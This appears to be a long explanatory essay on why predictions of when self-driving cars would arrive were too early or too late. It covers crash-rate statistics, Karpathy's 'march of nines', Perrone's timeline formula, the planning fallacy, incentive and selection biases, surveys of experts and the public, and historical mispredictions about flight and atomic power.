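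Comparing them with RAND's figure would be unfair in the other direction. A crash between two human drivers counts as one crash in the national total, although the total mileage includes both cars' miles, while a company's record includes every crash that any of its cars is in. Waymo points out that Americans have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles over the same distance. Comparing a company's crashed vehicles with the first number would make the company look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

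The record also combines many versions of the software, whereas the 3/r rule assumes a constant failure rate. If a new version has a new fault, miles driven with earlier versions provide no evidence of it. The comparison also covers only surface streets in places with little snow, so it could not have revealed problems with construction zones on freeways.

The injury record is also a weak guide to dates because it has hardly changed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier analysis by Kusano and colleagues, who found 80 percent fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million driverless miles. The figure is now 82 percent after 271 million miles. During that time Waymo expanded from a few cities to 14, and nobody could have predicted the timing from the injury rate. Forecasters have even less information about Waymo's competitors because, as IIHS notes, those companies don't publish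 their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

### Karpathy's nines

Karpathy describes getting from a demonstration to a product as a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, and one that works 99 percent of the time has two. Each new nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures, and he thinks each takes the same amount of work. By this account, a demonstration that works 90 percent of the time is only the first of many steps, even if it looks finished.

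How many nines a car needs depends on what counts as a failure. Patel suggested in the interview that a person makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles. For 10-mile rides, that is a mistake on one ride in 40,000, or between four and five nines. Matching the human death rate of about one death every 92 million miles takes about seven nines. Karpathy said driving needs so many because mistakes can injure people, though many other uses of AI can tolerate more mistakes.

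He estimated that Tesla gained "maybe three nines or two nines" in his five years there, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. This is one engineer's recollection, and he offered no measurements. The idea that every nine takes equal work is a rule of thumb. In the example of rare events above, each nine took 100 times as many miles as the one before, so the nines would come at a steady pace only if the company's fleet and tools improved just as fast.

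Even if Karpathy is right, the date remains very uncertain. Suppose a car in 2016 fails exactly once every 10,000 miles and has to get to once every 100 million. That takes four tenfold improvements. If each could take anywhere from one to four years, the car will be ready after 4 to 16 years, so between 2020 and 2032. The range is this wide even though the example assumes we know exactly how reliable the car is in 2016 and how reliable it has to become.

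The middle of that range is much more likely than the ends if the stages vary independently. Fast stages then tend to offset slow ones, and there is about a 90 percent chance that the total will be between 7 and 13 years. But if one cause makes all four stages fast or all four slow, such as how well a method learns from rare events, any total from 4 to 16 years could be equally likely. This second case seems closer to the truth for a single company that uses the same method throughout. If the forecaster is also unsure whether the car needs three, four or five more nines, the range widens to 3 to 20 years.

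### Predicting a date from disengagements

A forecaster could instead try to measure progress by how far test cars travel between disengagements, the moments when the driver takes over from the software. If that distance grows steadily, it seems possible to extend the trend and estimate when it will reach a safe level.

According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), Waymo's test cars had 21 disengagements in 628,839 miles in 2020, or about one every 30,000 miles. Suppose a forecaster decides that the cars will be ready when they go 92 million miles between disengagements, which is how far Americans drive for each road death. That is about 3,100 times as far. If the distance doubles every year, the cars will be ready in about 2032, and if it grows by 30 percent a year, in about 2051. Both forecasts would have been wrong, because Waymo opened its driverless service in October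 2020, before the year's figures were complete.

The target was wrong because most disengagements would not have led to a crash, let alone a death. Companies study each one afterwards to work out what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. The forecaster therefore needs to know what share of disengagements would have ended in a crash. The same paper treats one disengagement every 60,000 miles as equivalent to one accident every 750,000 to 3 million miles, which assumes that between 1 in 12 and 1 in 50 disengagements would have ended in an accident. The paper also misquotes Waymo's crash results, so its numbers should be treated with caution, but any such estimate will depend on a share that outsiders cannot check.

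The trend in distance between disengagements can also mislead. A company can increase the distance by testing on easier roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before they take over. If it moves its tests to a harder city, the distance may shrink even while the software improves.

A driverless service can also start while its cars still often need human help. Waymo's remote staff in California help stopped cars about 150 times as often per mile as its test drivers took over in 2020. The comparison is loose because advising a stopped car is different from having to take over the driving. That difference matters because a car can operate without a driver if it can stop safely and wait whenever it needs help. A count of disengagements doesn't measure how well it does that.

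### A formula that gives 2081

Paul Perrone, who runs a company that develops self-driving vehicles, tried to replace guesses about dates with a calculation. Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, adds up the time that each stage of the work should take:

years from 2024 = max(0.7L, C) + 0.3L + P + A

L is the learning time, during which the cars drive until engineers have found and fixed enough failures. C is the wait for fast enough car computers. He assumes 70 percent of the learning can happen during that wait and the rest has to come after it. P is the time for a final test without failures, based on the 3/r rule, and A is the time for production and official approval.

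For robotaxis in general use, L is 51 years, C is 21, P is about 9 months and A is 5 years. The formula gives almost 57 years, or a date of 2081. For privately owned cars it gives 2067. This order is odd, because a taxi can stay in one city and a private car has to go wherever its owner wants. Private cars come first because Perrone assumes that a fatal crash kills two people if it involves a robotaxi and one if it involves a private car. If he had assumed one death for both, the formula would give 2053 for robotaxis.

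The assumption about how fast the cars learn matters even more. In the formula, the failure rate is proportional to the miles driven raised to the power −β, so a higher β means faster learning. Perrone sets β at 0.4, but his illustration uses a range of 0.3 to 0.5. The table shows what his formula gives for robotaxis at each value, with everything else unchanged.

| β | Increase in total miles needed to cut failures by nine-tenths | Learning time, L | Year of arrival |
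|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,150 times | 195,000 years | About 197,000 |
| 0.4 | 316 times | 51 years | 2081 |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 4 months | 2051 |

A forecaster would need to know β very precisely to get a useful date from this. The example of rare events above corresponds to a β of 0.5 only because its numbers were chosen to be simple.

When learning is fast, the date depends instead on how long it takes for computers to become fast enough. Perrone starts from a planning method in which the work doubles with each additional moving object the car has to consider, and he assumes that car computers double in speed every two and a half years. Each additional pedestrian or vehicle therefore delays robotaxis by two and a half years. He assumes 55 objects, and with 45 there would be no wait. He reduces the total to allow for shortcuts in real software, but the size of the reduction is also his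 estimate.

Waymo's expansion doesn't refute these dates, because Perrone classes its service as a pilot that relies on remote help and restricted areas. He describes his results as rough estimates and asks other researchers to fit the constants to real data. The year 2081 results mostly from choosing 0.4, but his formula is useful for showing that the durations of stages that must happen in sequence add up, and that faster computers won't help much if learning is the slow part.

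Fitting β to real data would be difficult. The only long public record is Waymo's, where injury crashes went from 80 percent below the human rate to 82 percent below it while the miles driven grew 38-fold. Taken literally, those figures give a β of about 0.03, and the formula would then predict a wait for robotaxis far longer than the age of the universe. But nearly half of those injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and Understanding AI found that the other vehicle usually ran into the Waymo, which better software can do little to prevent. To estimate how fast the cars are improving, a forecaster would need a count of the failures that Waymo's engineers find and fix, and Waymo doesn't publish one.

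## Why published dates tend to be too early

Rare events explain why self-driving cars took so long to become reliable, but not why the published dates were too early. Anyone who understood how hard the work was could have named a later year.

Published dates can be too early even when nobody is careless or lying. People who plan a project tend to leave out delays, people who announce a date often gain from an early one, and reporters tend to repeat the earliest dates they hear. If planning errors were the main cause, experts with nothing to sell would also give dates that are too early. If incentives were the main cause, companies would give earlier dates than everyone else. If reporters' choices were the main cause, the average forecast would be about right and only the well-known ones would be too early. Several surveys of experts and the public about self-driving cars make it possible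 to test these explanations.

### People who plan honestly still finish late

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the "planning fallacy", the common mistake of expecting one's own project to go to plan despite knowing that similar projects usually ran late.

Kahneman had made the mistake himself. In the 1970s he led a team writing a textbook on decision making for Israeli schools, and he asked everyone to write down how long it would take. Their answers ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked one member, an expert on school curricula, how long comparable teams had needed. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. Yet his own estimate for this team had been about two years, like everyone else's. The team took eight years to finish the book.

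Buehler, Griffin and Ross measured the effect in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They asked 37 psychology students to predict when they would finish their theses. The students' average prediction was 34 days, or 49 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The students took an average of 56 days. Only about 30 percent finished by their predicted date, and fewer than half finished by their worst-case date.

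In other experiments, the three psychologists asked students to think aloud as they made their predictions. The students talked mostly about how they would do the work and seldom about how long similar work had taken them. They blamed their past delays on outside causes that seemed unlikely to happen again. When the psychologists had students connect their past experience to the new task, about 60 percent finished on time, compared with about 30 percent of students who made their predictions in the usual way. By contrast, people who predicted when someone else would finish expected the work to take longer than it did.

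A thesis is too different from a self-driving car for these results to show how many years to add to a carmaker's date. But the students' excuses resemble the car industry's. A fatal crash, a pandemic and a suspended permit each delayed companies after 2017, and each looked like bad luck that would not recur. A planner in 2016 could not have predicted any one of them, but could have expected some setback of this kind.

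### How small risks of delay add up

A plan with many steps will probably run late even if each step will probably be on time. Suppose a company has to complete ten steps, one after another, before it can open a taxi service. Each step has a 90 percent chance of taking the planned six months and a 10 percent chance of taking three years. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten will be on time is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent.

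| Steps that run late | Chance | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 5 years |
| One | 39% | 7.5 years |
| Two | 19% | 10 years |
| Three or more | 7% | 12.5 years or more |

The company's engineers could truthfully say that each step will probably take six months. If they add up these times, they get five years, but on average the steps take seven and a half years in total. The average is longer because a step can run years late but can't finish years early.

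Real steps are rarely independent. A bad crash, for example, can delay a permit, raise insurance costs and scare off passengers. So finishing on time and finishing very late are both more likely than the table shows.

Planners also leave steps out. A commenter on Paul Christiano's (2023) post about the bets he had lost on self-driving cars wrote that people often see that engineers are about to overcome what everyone considers the main obstacle. The engineers then discover many smaller problems that they must also solve before anyone can use the product. Another commenter pointed to the steam engine, which engineers improved for about a century before anyone used it widely in boats. A planner who listed only six of the steps in the ten-step example would expect to finish in three years and would put the chance of finishing them all on time at 53 percent.

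### Permits, insurance, costs and crashes

Many of the steps for self-driving cars had little to do with software. In California, a company needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run cars without drivers, and from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. Waymo received its first California permit to test without drivers in October 2018, but could not charge for driverless rides until August 2023. Regulators did not cause the whole delay, since Waymo spent much of that time improving its cars. But the commission did postpone its vote on Waymo's fares, as a reader of Christiano's post noted in mid-2023.

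Rules also differ from place to place. *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future* (Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues, 2023), a review of American forecasts, notes that federal guidance was only advisory and that each state wrote its own laws. Michigan, for example, required special license plates for self-driving cars, while Virginia did not. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the European Union adopted rules in 2022 for approving fully automated driving systems, but that national traffic laws decide whether the cars can carry passengers. A company can therefore satisfy one authority and still be unable to operate. Only Germany and France allowed such services.

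Insurers had to price a new kind of risk using crash data that the car companies held. The cars were also expensive. In the early years of Google's project, a roof-mounted lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, cost about $75,000, more than most new cars. The price was a bigger obstacle for taxis than for demonstration cars, because a taxi has to earn back what it costs.

A crash can suddenly change a schedule. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee at the wheel had been watching a video on a phone. Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and the company kept its self-driving cars off public roads everywhere for about nine months. Toyota also paused its tests in the United States, although its cars were not involved.

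The Cruise crash of October 2023 had a more lasting effect. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. Officials said the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars and had not at first shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November. General Motors closed the taxi business a year later, after spending about $10 billion on it, and said that expanding would take too much time and money. A forecaster who studied only Cruise's software would have missed much of what decided the company's future.

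The pandemic also delayed the industry. Waymo stopped carrying passengers near Phoenix in March 2020 and did not resume until October. Agrawal and colleagues report that demand for shared rides fell, and that Uber and Lyft sold their self-driving divisions to save money. They add that the pandemic may have helped delivery robots, because customers wanted to avoid contact with people.

These delays are real, but companies have a reason to exaggerate how much they mattered, since it is more comfortable for an executive to blame officials than the company's own engineers. In McKinsey's *What's next for autonomous vehicles?*, a 2021 survey of 75 executives who worked on self-driving, 60 percent named regulation as the biggest obstacle. About the same share did so two years later in McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*, but its *Where to next?* found that high costs had taken first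 place by 2025. Arizona regulated these companies very lightly, yet no driverless service opened to the public there until late 2020. Permits and the pandemic can explain delays of months or a few years in particular places, but not most of the gap between the promises and what happened.

### What companies gain from an early date

A founder may be unable to fund a company without promising an early date. Investors value a payoff in five years far more than the same payoff in fifteen. Many venture capital funds also have to return their investors' money within about ten years, so a founder who honestly predicts fifteen years may get nothing from them.

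Established carmakers worried that without a date they would look as if they had fallen behind, because their shareholders had read that software companies were about to take over the industry. A date also helped to recruit engineers, who could choose among many employers, and to persuade suppliers to develop parts. Existing shareholders also gained if other people came to believe that the cars were close. McKinsey (2022) reported that investment in self-driving peaked in 2016 and 2017, when Lyft, Ford and Honda were giving 2020 or 2021 as their dates.

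The penalty for missing the date is much smaller and comes later. Mark Fields, the Ford chief executive who announced driverless cars for 2021, left the company in 2017. When all the large companies miss their dates together, no single one looks especially foolish. Lawsuits are also hard to win, as Tesla's investors found, partly because American securities law protects many forward-looking statements that carry suitable warnings.

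There is some evidence that people with more to gain name earlier dates. Agrawal and colleagues found that private companies were more optimistic than public bodies and researchers. McKinsey reported that start-ups in the 2021 survey expected the more advanced uses two to three years earlier than established companies did. But this doesn't prove that the start-ups were exaggerating. People who think a technology is close are more likely to start a company to build it, so founders would be more optimistic than average even if they all said what they believed.

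Wanting an early date can also change what people sincerely expect. Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald, in a 1997 paper on motivated reasoning, surveyed people about when they would file their tax returns. Those who expected a refund predicted that they would file early, but their predictions were more overoptimistic than other people's. People offered money to finish a laboratory task quickly predicted faster times but hardly worked any faster. An executive with shares in the company may therefore give an early date that serves their interests and still believe it.

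### Why the most quoted date is too early

Suppose 20 forecasters have no bias. Each one's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years, so about two-thirds of them will be within five years of the right date. A reporter asks all 20 and puts the earliest answer in the headline.

Any one forecaster has about a 16 percent chance of being more than five years too early. With 20 forecasters, the chance that at least one will be is 1 − 0.84^20, or about 97 percent, and the earliest of the 20 dates is the one that makes the headline. The earliest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the middle, which here is 9.3 years too early. The average error grows as the reporter asks more people.

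| Forecasters asked | Average error of the earliest date |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 5 | 5.8 years too early |
| 20 | 9.3 years too early |
| 100 | 12.5 years too early |

The effect is smaller if the forecasters share information and tend to be wrong in the same direction. If half of the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, the earliest of the 20 forecasts will be about 6.6 years too early on average. But published forecasts can vary more than the example assumes. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center collected 209 predictions about automated driving for *Monitoring and Forecasting of Key Functions and Technologies for Automated Driving* (2022), and the dates for Level 4 had a standard deviation of 8.1 years. With that much variation, the earliest of 20 independent forecasts would be about 15 years too early on average. Some of the variation must come from people using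 "Level 4" to mean different things, so the 15-year figure is only a rough guide.

This bias appears when people first publish a prediction. Lists of famous failures have a separate bias, because their writers choose predictions after the deadline has passed. A story about old mistakes can have both, because its writer picks the worst dates from those that reporters had already chosen for being early.

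Investors also select for early dates. An investor who expects a start-up to have a product in three years will pay more for it than one who expects it to take ten, so the most optimistic bidder tends to end up owning the company and speaking about its plans. Researchers then repeat the dates they read. Agrawal and colleagues read 633 articles in full and found that 100 of them contained a date for self-driving passenger cars, but most of these had taken the date from another source. After following the citations back, they were left with 43 articles that made their own prediction. A reader who saw the same date in several papers could easily have thought that several groups had reached it independently.

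### What experts and the public expected

A survey avoids the reporter's bias because it counts the cautious answers along with the bold ones. Steven Underwood of the University of Michigan–Dearborn published one of the earliest surveys in *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems* (2014). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of everyone's anonymous answers before each new round. Twenty specialists in robotics, cars and transportation completed three rounds over a year. The table shows their final answers for when each system would reach the market. The median is the middle answer.

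| System | Median | Middle half of answers | What existed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow shuttle on a closed site | 2016 | 2015–2017 | Trials from about 2016, mostly with attendants |
| Freeway driving, with a driver who takes over when asked | 2018 | 2017–2019 | Honda's system for slow traffic, from 2021, and later Mercedes's |
| Freeway driving that copes with its own failures | 2019 | 2018–2022 | Robotaxis in some cities, but no private cars |
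| The same on freeways and ordinary streets | 2025 | 2024–2028 | Robotaxis in some cities, but no private cars |
| Any trip, with no human help | 2030 | 2025–2035 | Nothing yet |

The experts agreed most closely about the systems they thought were nearest, and they were most clearly wrong about two of those. Three-quarters of them expected that by 2022 cars would be able to drive themselves on freeways and handle their own system failures, but no private car could do this in 2026. Their date for self-driving cars on ordinary streets looks much better if robotaxis count.

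The panel gave nine answers of "never" across the various systems in the first round, but only one in the third. Underwood takes this as a sign of growing confidence, but the panelists may have moved toward the majority after seeing what the others thought. He also put the questions to 217 people at a conference in San Francisco and 157 at another in Detroit. They saw the panel's results before they answered, so the San Francisco audience's almost identical dates are weak support for the panel's forecasts. Where the dates differed, the audience's tended to be a year or two later.

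The public was more optimistic. In *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?*, Bazilinskyy, Kyriakidis and colleagues combined 15 online surveys from June 2014 to January 2019, with usable answers from 18,970 people in 128 countries. The median respondent expected most cars in their country to drive themselves by 2030, the year Underwood's experts had named for the first such car to go on sale. The two forecasts can hardly both be right, because new car technology takes years to spread. Electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid, came out in 1995 and took 20 years to reach most cars on American roads. At that pace, self-driving cars would have had to be on sale by 2010 to be in the majority by 2030.

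The share of people who answered 2020 fell from between 15 and 22 percent in the 2014 to 2016 surveys to between 3 and 5 percent in the 2018 surveys. Bazilinskyy and colleagues describe this as the public lowering its expectations, though by 2018 it was clear that most cars would not be driving themselves in two years. The overall median barely moved. Among 5,237 people who gave a year in more than one survey, 39 percent moved their answer later and 35 percent moved it earlier, so many of them may have been guessing. Most of the surveys did not define "fully automatically", and some people may have been thinking of something like Tesla's Autopilot. People who had heard of Google's car or Autopilot gave earlier dates than those who had not. In a comparison group of 38 students and staff at a Dutch technical university, the median was 2040, compared with 2028 for the Dutch people who had answered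 online.

The German collection of 209 predictions is the most direct test of whether the optimism came from companies. The predictions came from 67 studies published between 2013 and 2021, and their median dates were 2025 for Level 4 and 2030 for Level 5. Leaving out predictions from carmakers and their suppliers didn't change the medians. It made the averages later by one year for Level 4 and five for Level 5, mostly because a few extreme answers, such as 2100, then counted for more. Consultants, government bodies and research institutes seem to have typically given the same dates as the companies. But some may have copied the companies' dates, as Agrawal and colleagues found that many articles did, so they might have been less optimistic on their own.

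The researchers also asked specialists when the necessary sensors and other parts would be ready. The specialists expected some parts to be ready only three or four years after the dates the publications gave for the cars, which suggested that 2030 was too early for Level 5. The check was careful, but only 11 of the 81 invited specialists agreed to take part, and about half of those completed the second round.

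In *Automated Vehicles*, Kroesen, Milakis and van Wee (2023) surveyed 61 members of a European research network, most of them academics, in December 2018. A year later, 19 of them answered again. Both times, the 19 gave a median of 2030 for the first sale of a fully automated car in their country. But their date for when such cars would make up half of new sales moved from 2045 to 2050, and their date for all new sales moved from 2060 to 2070. With only 19 people, most of whom probably gave round numbers, a few changes of mind could have produced these shifts.

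McKinsey's surveys of the industry show expected dates slipping over a longer period. In 2021, executives expected Level 4 driving in private cars on highways by 2024 or 2025, and in cities two or three years after that. In the summer of 2023, the expected date for cities was 2030. In January 2025, according to the transport news site Movemnt, McKinsey surveyed 91 people and the date was 2032. The date for cities was six or seven years away in the first survey and about seven years away in the last. The executives' forecasts allowed more time than Elon Musk's but slipped about as fast.

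The robotaxi forecasts in the same surveys are less discouraging. Executives surveyed in 2021 expected large services in 2026 or later, and those surveyed in 2025 expected them around the world in 2030. McKinsey calls this a delay of one year from the 2023 survey, but 2030 was already the date in its 2023 article, so the date may not have moved. Once the first services had opened, people had something to base their estimates on.

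Forecasts for full automation have become more cautious. When Duboz and colleagues interviewed seven specialists in 2023, five thought Level 5 would still be unavailable in 2050. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that early forecasts put mass adoption in the 2020s, and predicts large robotaxi services in only a limited number of cities over the next decade.

Planning error seems to explain part of the problem, because academics and others with nothing to sell also gave dates that were too early for several systems. Incentives and selection help explain why the promises people remember, such as millions of driverless cars by 2020, were so much earlier than the typical expert's forecast.

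### What insiders thought in 2016

Christiano doubts that most experts were overoptimistic. In 2016 he gave a 60 percent chance that people would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023, and he easily found people to bet against him. Almost everyone he talked to thought even 50 percent was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. He thinks people believe there was wild optimism because of high company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk. A high valuation doesn't require much optimism, since investors can sensibly pay a lot for a modest chance of owning a huge business.

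This testimony is useful because it includes people who never published a date, but it is one person's memory of conversations seven years earlier, with acquaintances who may not have been typical of the industry. Others remember the industry's expectations differently. In *Self-driving car revolution is coming, but slowly* (Schreiber, 2023), the technology chief of the parts maker Forvia said that five years earlier his industry had expected many cars to have significant autonomy by 2025.

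Some professionals did express doubts. In a 2014 survey of 3,500 transport professionals in London, cited by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, only 10 percent expected Level 4 cars to be common on British roads by 2030, and 30 percent said they never would be. Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020), three MIT researchers, expected fully automated driving to stay limited to certain regions and climates for at least ten years. Their forecast has held up well in the six years since.

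The surveys and Christiano's account can be reconciled. Someone who thought that the first Level 4 car would probably go on sale in 2025 would also have thought it unlikely that ten cities would have driverless taxis by the middle of 2023. That person could have taken Christiano's bet while being as optimistic as Underwood's panel. The skeptics were right about 2023, but the tenth city came in 2026, about three years after the deadline. They had said only that his date was too early, so nobody can tell whether they expected the tenth city in 2026 or in 2046.

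Christiano now thinks that 30 to 40 percent would have been a reasonable estimate in 2016, and that 10 percent would have been about as bad as his estimate of 60 percent. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field and says he should have given more weight to the experts, who knew about obstacles that were hard to put into words.

### Correcting a forecast with similar cases

The usual remedy for the planning fallacy is reference-class forecasting. The forecaster puts the plan aside, finds a set of similar past projects, and looks at how long they took, as Kahneman did when he asked about other textbook teams. The planner's own estimate may still be worth something, so Kahneman and Tversky proposed combining the two:

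forecast = class average + r × (planner's estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between such planners' estimates and the actual results, usually between 0 and 1. If the estimates have been useless, r is 0 and the forecast is the class average. Suppose similar projects took 12 years on average, the company estimates 4, and r is 0.3. The forecast is then 12 + 0.3 × (4 − 12), or 9.6 years.

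Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large construction projects, helped turn this idea into a procedure for public works. Consultants used it in 2004 to check the budget for a tram line in Edinburgh. The planners had allowed £320 million, including a reserve for overruns. Based on earlier rail projects, the consultants estimated that the city would need £400 million for an 80 percent chance of staying within budget. Their figure was closer than the planners' but still far too low. The line cost £776 million and opened about three years late, even though the city built only part of the planned route.

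Rail projects at least resemble one another, but for a new technology, the class of precedents a forecaster chooses can determine the forecast. Suppose someone in October 2020, when Waymo opened its service near Phoenix, wanted to predict when driverless taxis would be widespread. The table shows three precedents they might have used.

| Precedent | How long it took to spread | Date this suggests for driverless taxis |
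|---|---|---|
| Uber's ride-hailing app | About 4 years to reach 100 cities | 2024 |
| Electronic stability control | 20 years to reach most American cars | 2040 |
| Driverless metro trains | Most lines still have drivers more than 40 years after the first opened | After 2060 |

A proper reference class would contain many cases of each kind, and these three do not measure exactly the same thing. But more cases would not settle which kind to use, because a driverless taxi resembles all three. It is like Uber because passengers order it with an app and it uses existing roads. It is like stability control because somebody has to build and pay for the equipment in every car. It is also like a driverless train because it replaces a paid driver and has to satisfy safety officials.

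Past predictions about self-driving cars might seem the most relevant class, but they could have misled a forecaster in 2015. Agrawal and colleagues quote the technology researcher Jameson Wetmore, who observed that for 50 years someone had always been saying the cars were 20 years away. Every such prediction that had come due by 2015 had failed, so a forecaster who relied on this class would have expected the next one to fail too. Yet in 2020, people in Chandler could hail a car with nobody at the wheel.

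To choose between the classes, a forecaster has to judge whether the main difficulty is finding customers, building cars or proving that they are safe. People who disagreed about the date already disagreed about this, so the method can't resolve their disagreement. Forecasters can at least rule out some of the answers as time passes. Six years after Chandler, Waymo was in 14 American cities, which was far behind Uber's pace but still consistent with either of the slower precedents.

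## Predictions that put a technology too far off

People have also predicted that some technologies would arrive decades later than they did. Doubling the horizon of every forecast to correct for the missed dates would have improved most of the dates for self-driving cars, but it would have made the forecasts that were already too late even worse.

### Flight

In the summer of 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright tested a glider in North Carolina that produced too little lift. According to Wilbur's later account, quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, the brothers considered their experiments a failure, and he predicted that people would fly some day but that it "would not be within our lifetime". The brothers flew a powered aircraft in December 1903.

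In a 1908 speech in Paris, reproduced in *Great Aviation Quotes*, Wilbur gave his prediction as 50 years. He was 34 when he made it, so he could not count on living that long. He said the mistake had put him off making predictions ever since. Orville remembered the figure as a thousand years.

The brothers already suspected an error in the standard calculation of lift. That autumn they tested small wings in a homemade wind tunnel, and the glider they built from the results in 1902 flew well. In August 1901 Wilbur could not tell whether they faced a mistake that would take months to correct or a problem that would take fifty years, because the glider would have flown just as badly in either case.

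The best-known forecast that put flight too far off appeared in the New York Times on October 9, 1903, two days after a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River. The editorial writer supposed that a bird might need a thousand years to evolve from rudimentary wings to easy flight, or ten thousand if it started with no wings, and concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in "from one million to ten million years". The Wright brothers flew 69 days later. EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*, from an American association of aviation enthusiasts, takes its title from the difference between one million years and those 69 days.

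The writer clearly thought flying machines were a waste of effort, but the figure of millions of years was probably meant as mockery, not as an estimate. In the full text, which a forum user called AernaLingus posted, the writer jokes that Langley's pilot wore a cork jacket to keep warm in the upper atmosphere. The figure also depends on first removing "such little drawbacks" as the relation between the weight and strength of materials.

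Several scientists and engineers made more serious predictions against flight. EAA quotes the physicist Lord Kelvin, who told a newspaper in 1902 that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful, and the engineer William Worby Beaumont, who wrote in January 1900 that the present generation would not fly. The astronomer Simon Newcomb published an article against human flight less than two months before the Wrights succeeded. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, such articles were one reason most Americans dismissed the first reports of the brothers' flights. Predictions that put a technology too far off can therefore mislead people even after it has arrived.

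### Atomic power

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Nine years later, physicists in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor.

Reports differ on what Rutherford had dismissed. The physics blog Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reprints a long passage from the London Times in which he discussed experiments that fired protons at atoms. A proton that hit a nucleus could release far more energy than it carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so on average the experimenters could not expect to gain energy. Shorter reports left out the protons. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), in the journal Nature, warned that hopes of power from atomic transmutation were "the merest moonshine". *Splitting the Atom* (1933),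 in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, reported that experiments had proved this.

Rutherford was right about protons. Backreaction compares the method to making antimatter at CERN and using it as fuel. Europhysics News (2011) points out that his remark holds for any single reaction, but that a chain reaction changed the situation. In a chain reaction, each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others, so nobody has to spend energy on a new particle for every reaction. Szilard thought of this soon after reading about the speech, but physicists did not discover a suitable reaction, uranium fission, until 1938. The Nature report had also predicted that the neutron would prove "a very powerful weapon of research". So the physicists in Leicester already knew of the particle that would make atomic power possible, but a calculation about protons could not show what neutrons would do.

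The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford hid his real view to delay a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that Rutherford feared the release of the atom's energy before people had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's private forecast was better than his public statements, but anyone who relied on those statements was still misled.

### Driving in traffic

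The economists Levy and Murnane (2004) began *The New Division of Labor* with a premature forecast. In 1964, a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling warned President Lyndon Johnson that computers would soon create mass unemployment. Forty years later, they had not. Levy and Murnane thought the committee had forgotten that computers are good at only some kinds of information processing. A computer could play good chess in 1964, but in 2004 nobody had programmed a machine to cross a crowded room and pick an apple from a bowl.

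In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane put driving in traffic among the tasks that would be hard to automate. They wrote that a left turn across oncoming cars involves so many factors that it was hard to imagine discovering the rules a driver follows. This view was reasonable at the time. In March 2004 the American defense research agency DARPA offered a million dollars for a driverless vehicle that could complete a desert course of about 142 miles, and the best entrant traveled a little over seven miles. But in October 2010 Google announced that its cars, with people ready to take over, had driven 140,000 miles on public roads.

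The argument was weak because it assumed that somebody would have to write the rules down. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, explains the difficulty of doing so with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi gave the skill of a driver as an example. Machine learning offers a way around this difficulty, because a program can find patterns in examples that no driver could put into words.

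The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee made Frank Levy and Richard Murnane's 2004 book a standard example of underestimating computers. *Frank Levy and Richard Murnane*, a web page of extracts from books that mention the pair, includes a passage by Brynjolfsson and McAfee in which the 2004 book "asserts that it is not automatable". Levy and Murnane's own wording was the weaker "hard to imagine", and they had written that the boundary between human and computer work shifts as computer scientists extend what computers can do. They were also writing about jobs, and people still drive nearly all American trucks in 2026. Levy and Murnane were wrong about how soon a car could drive in traffic, but someone who reacted in 2010 by predicting the end of truck driving within a decade would also have been wrong.

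### What a few famous mistakes can prove

People who warn about AI often use the stories about flight and atomic power to argue that experts can't rule out a technology. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* says Szilard invented the chain reaction less than 24 hours after Rutherford spoke. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord have cited Rutherford, Wilbur Wright and the physicist Enrico Fermi as examples. Fermi told Szilard in 1939 that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility" and oversaw one within four years.

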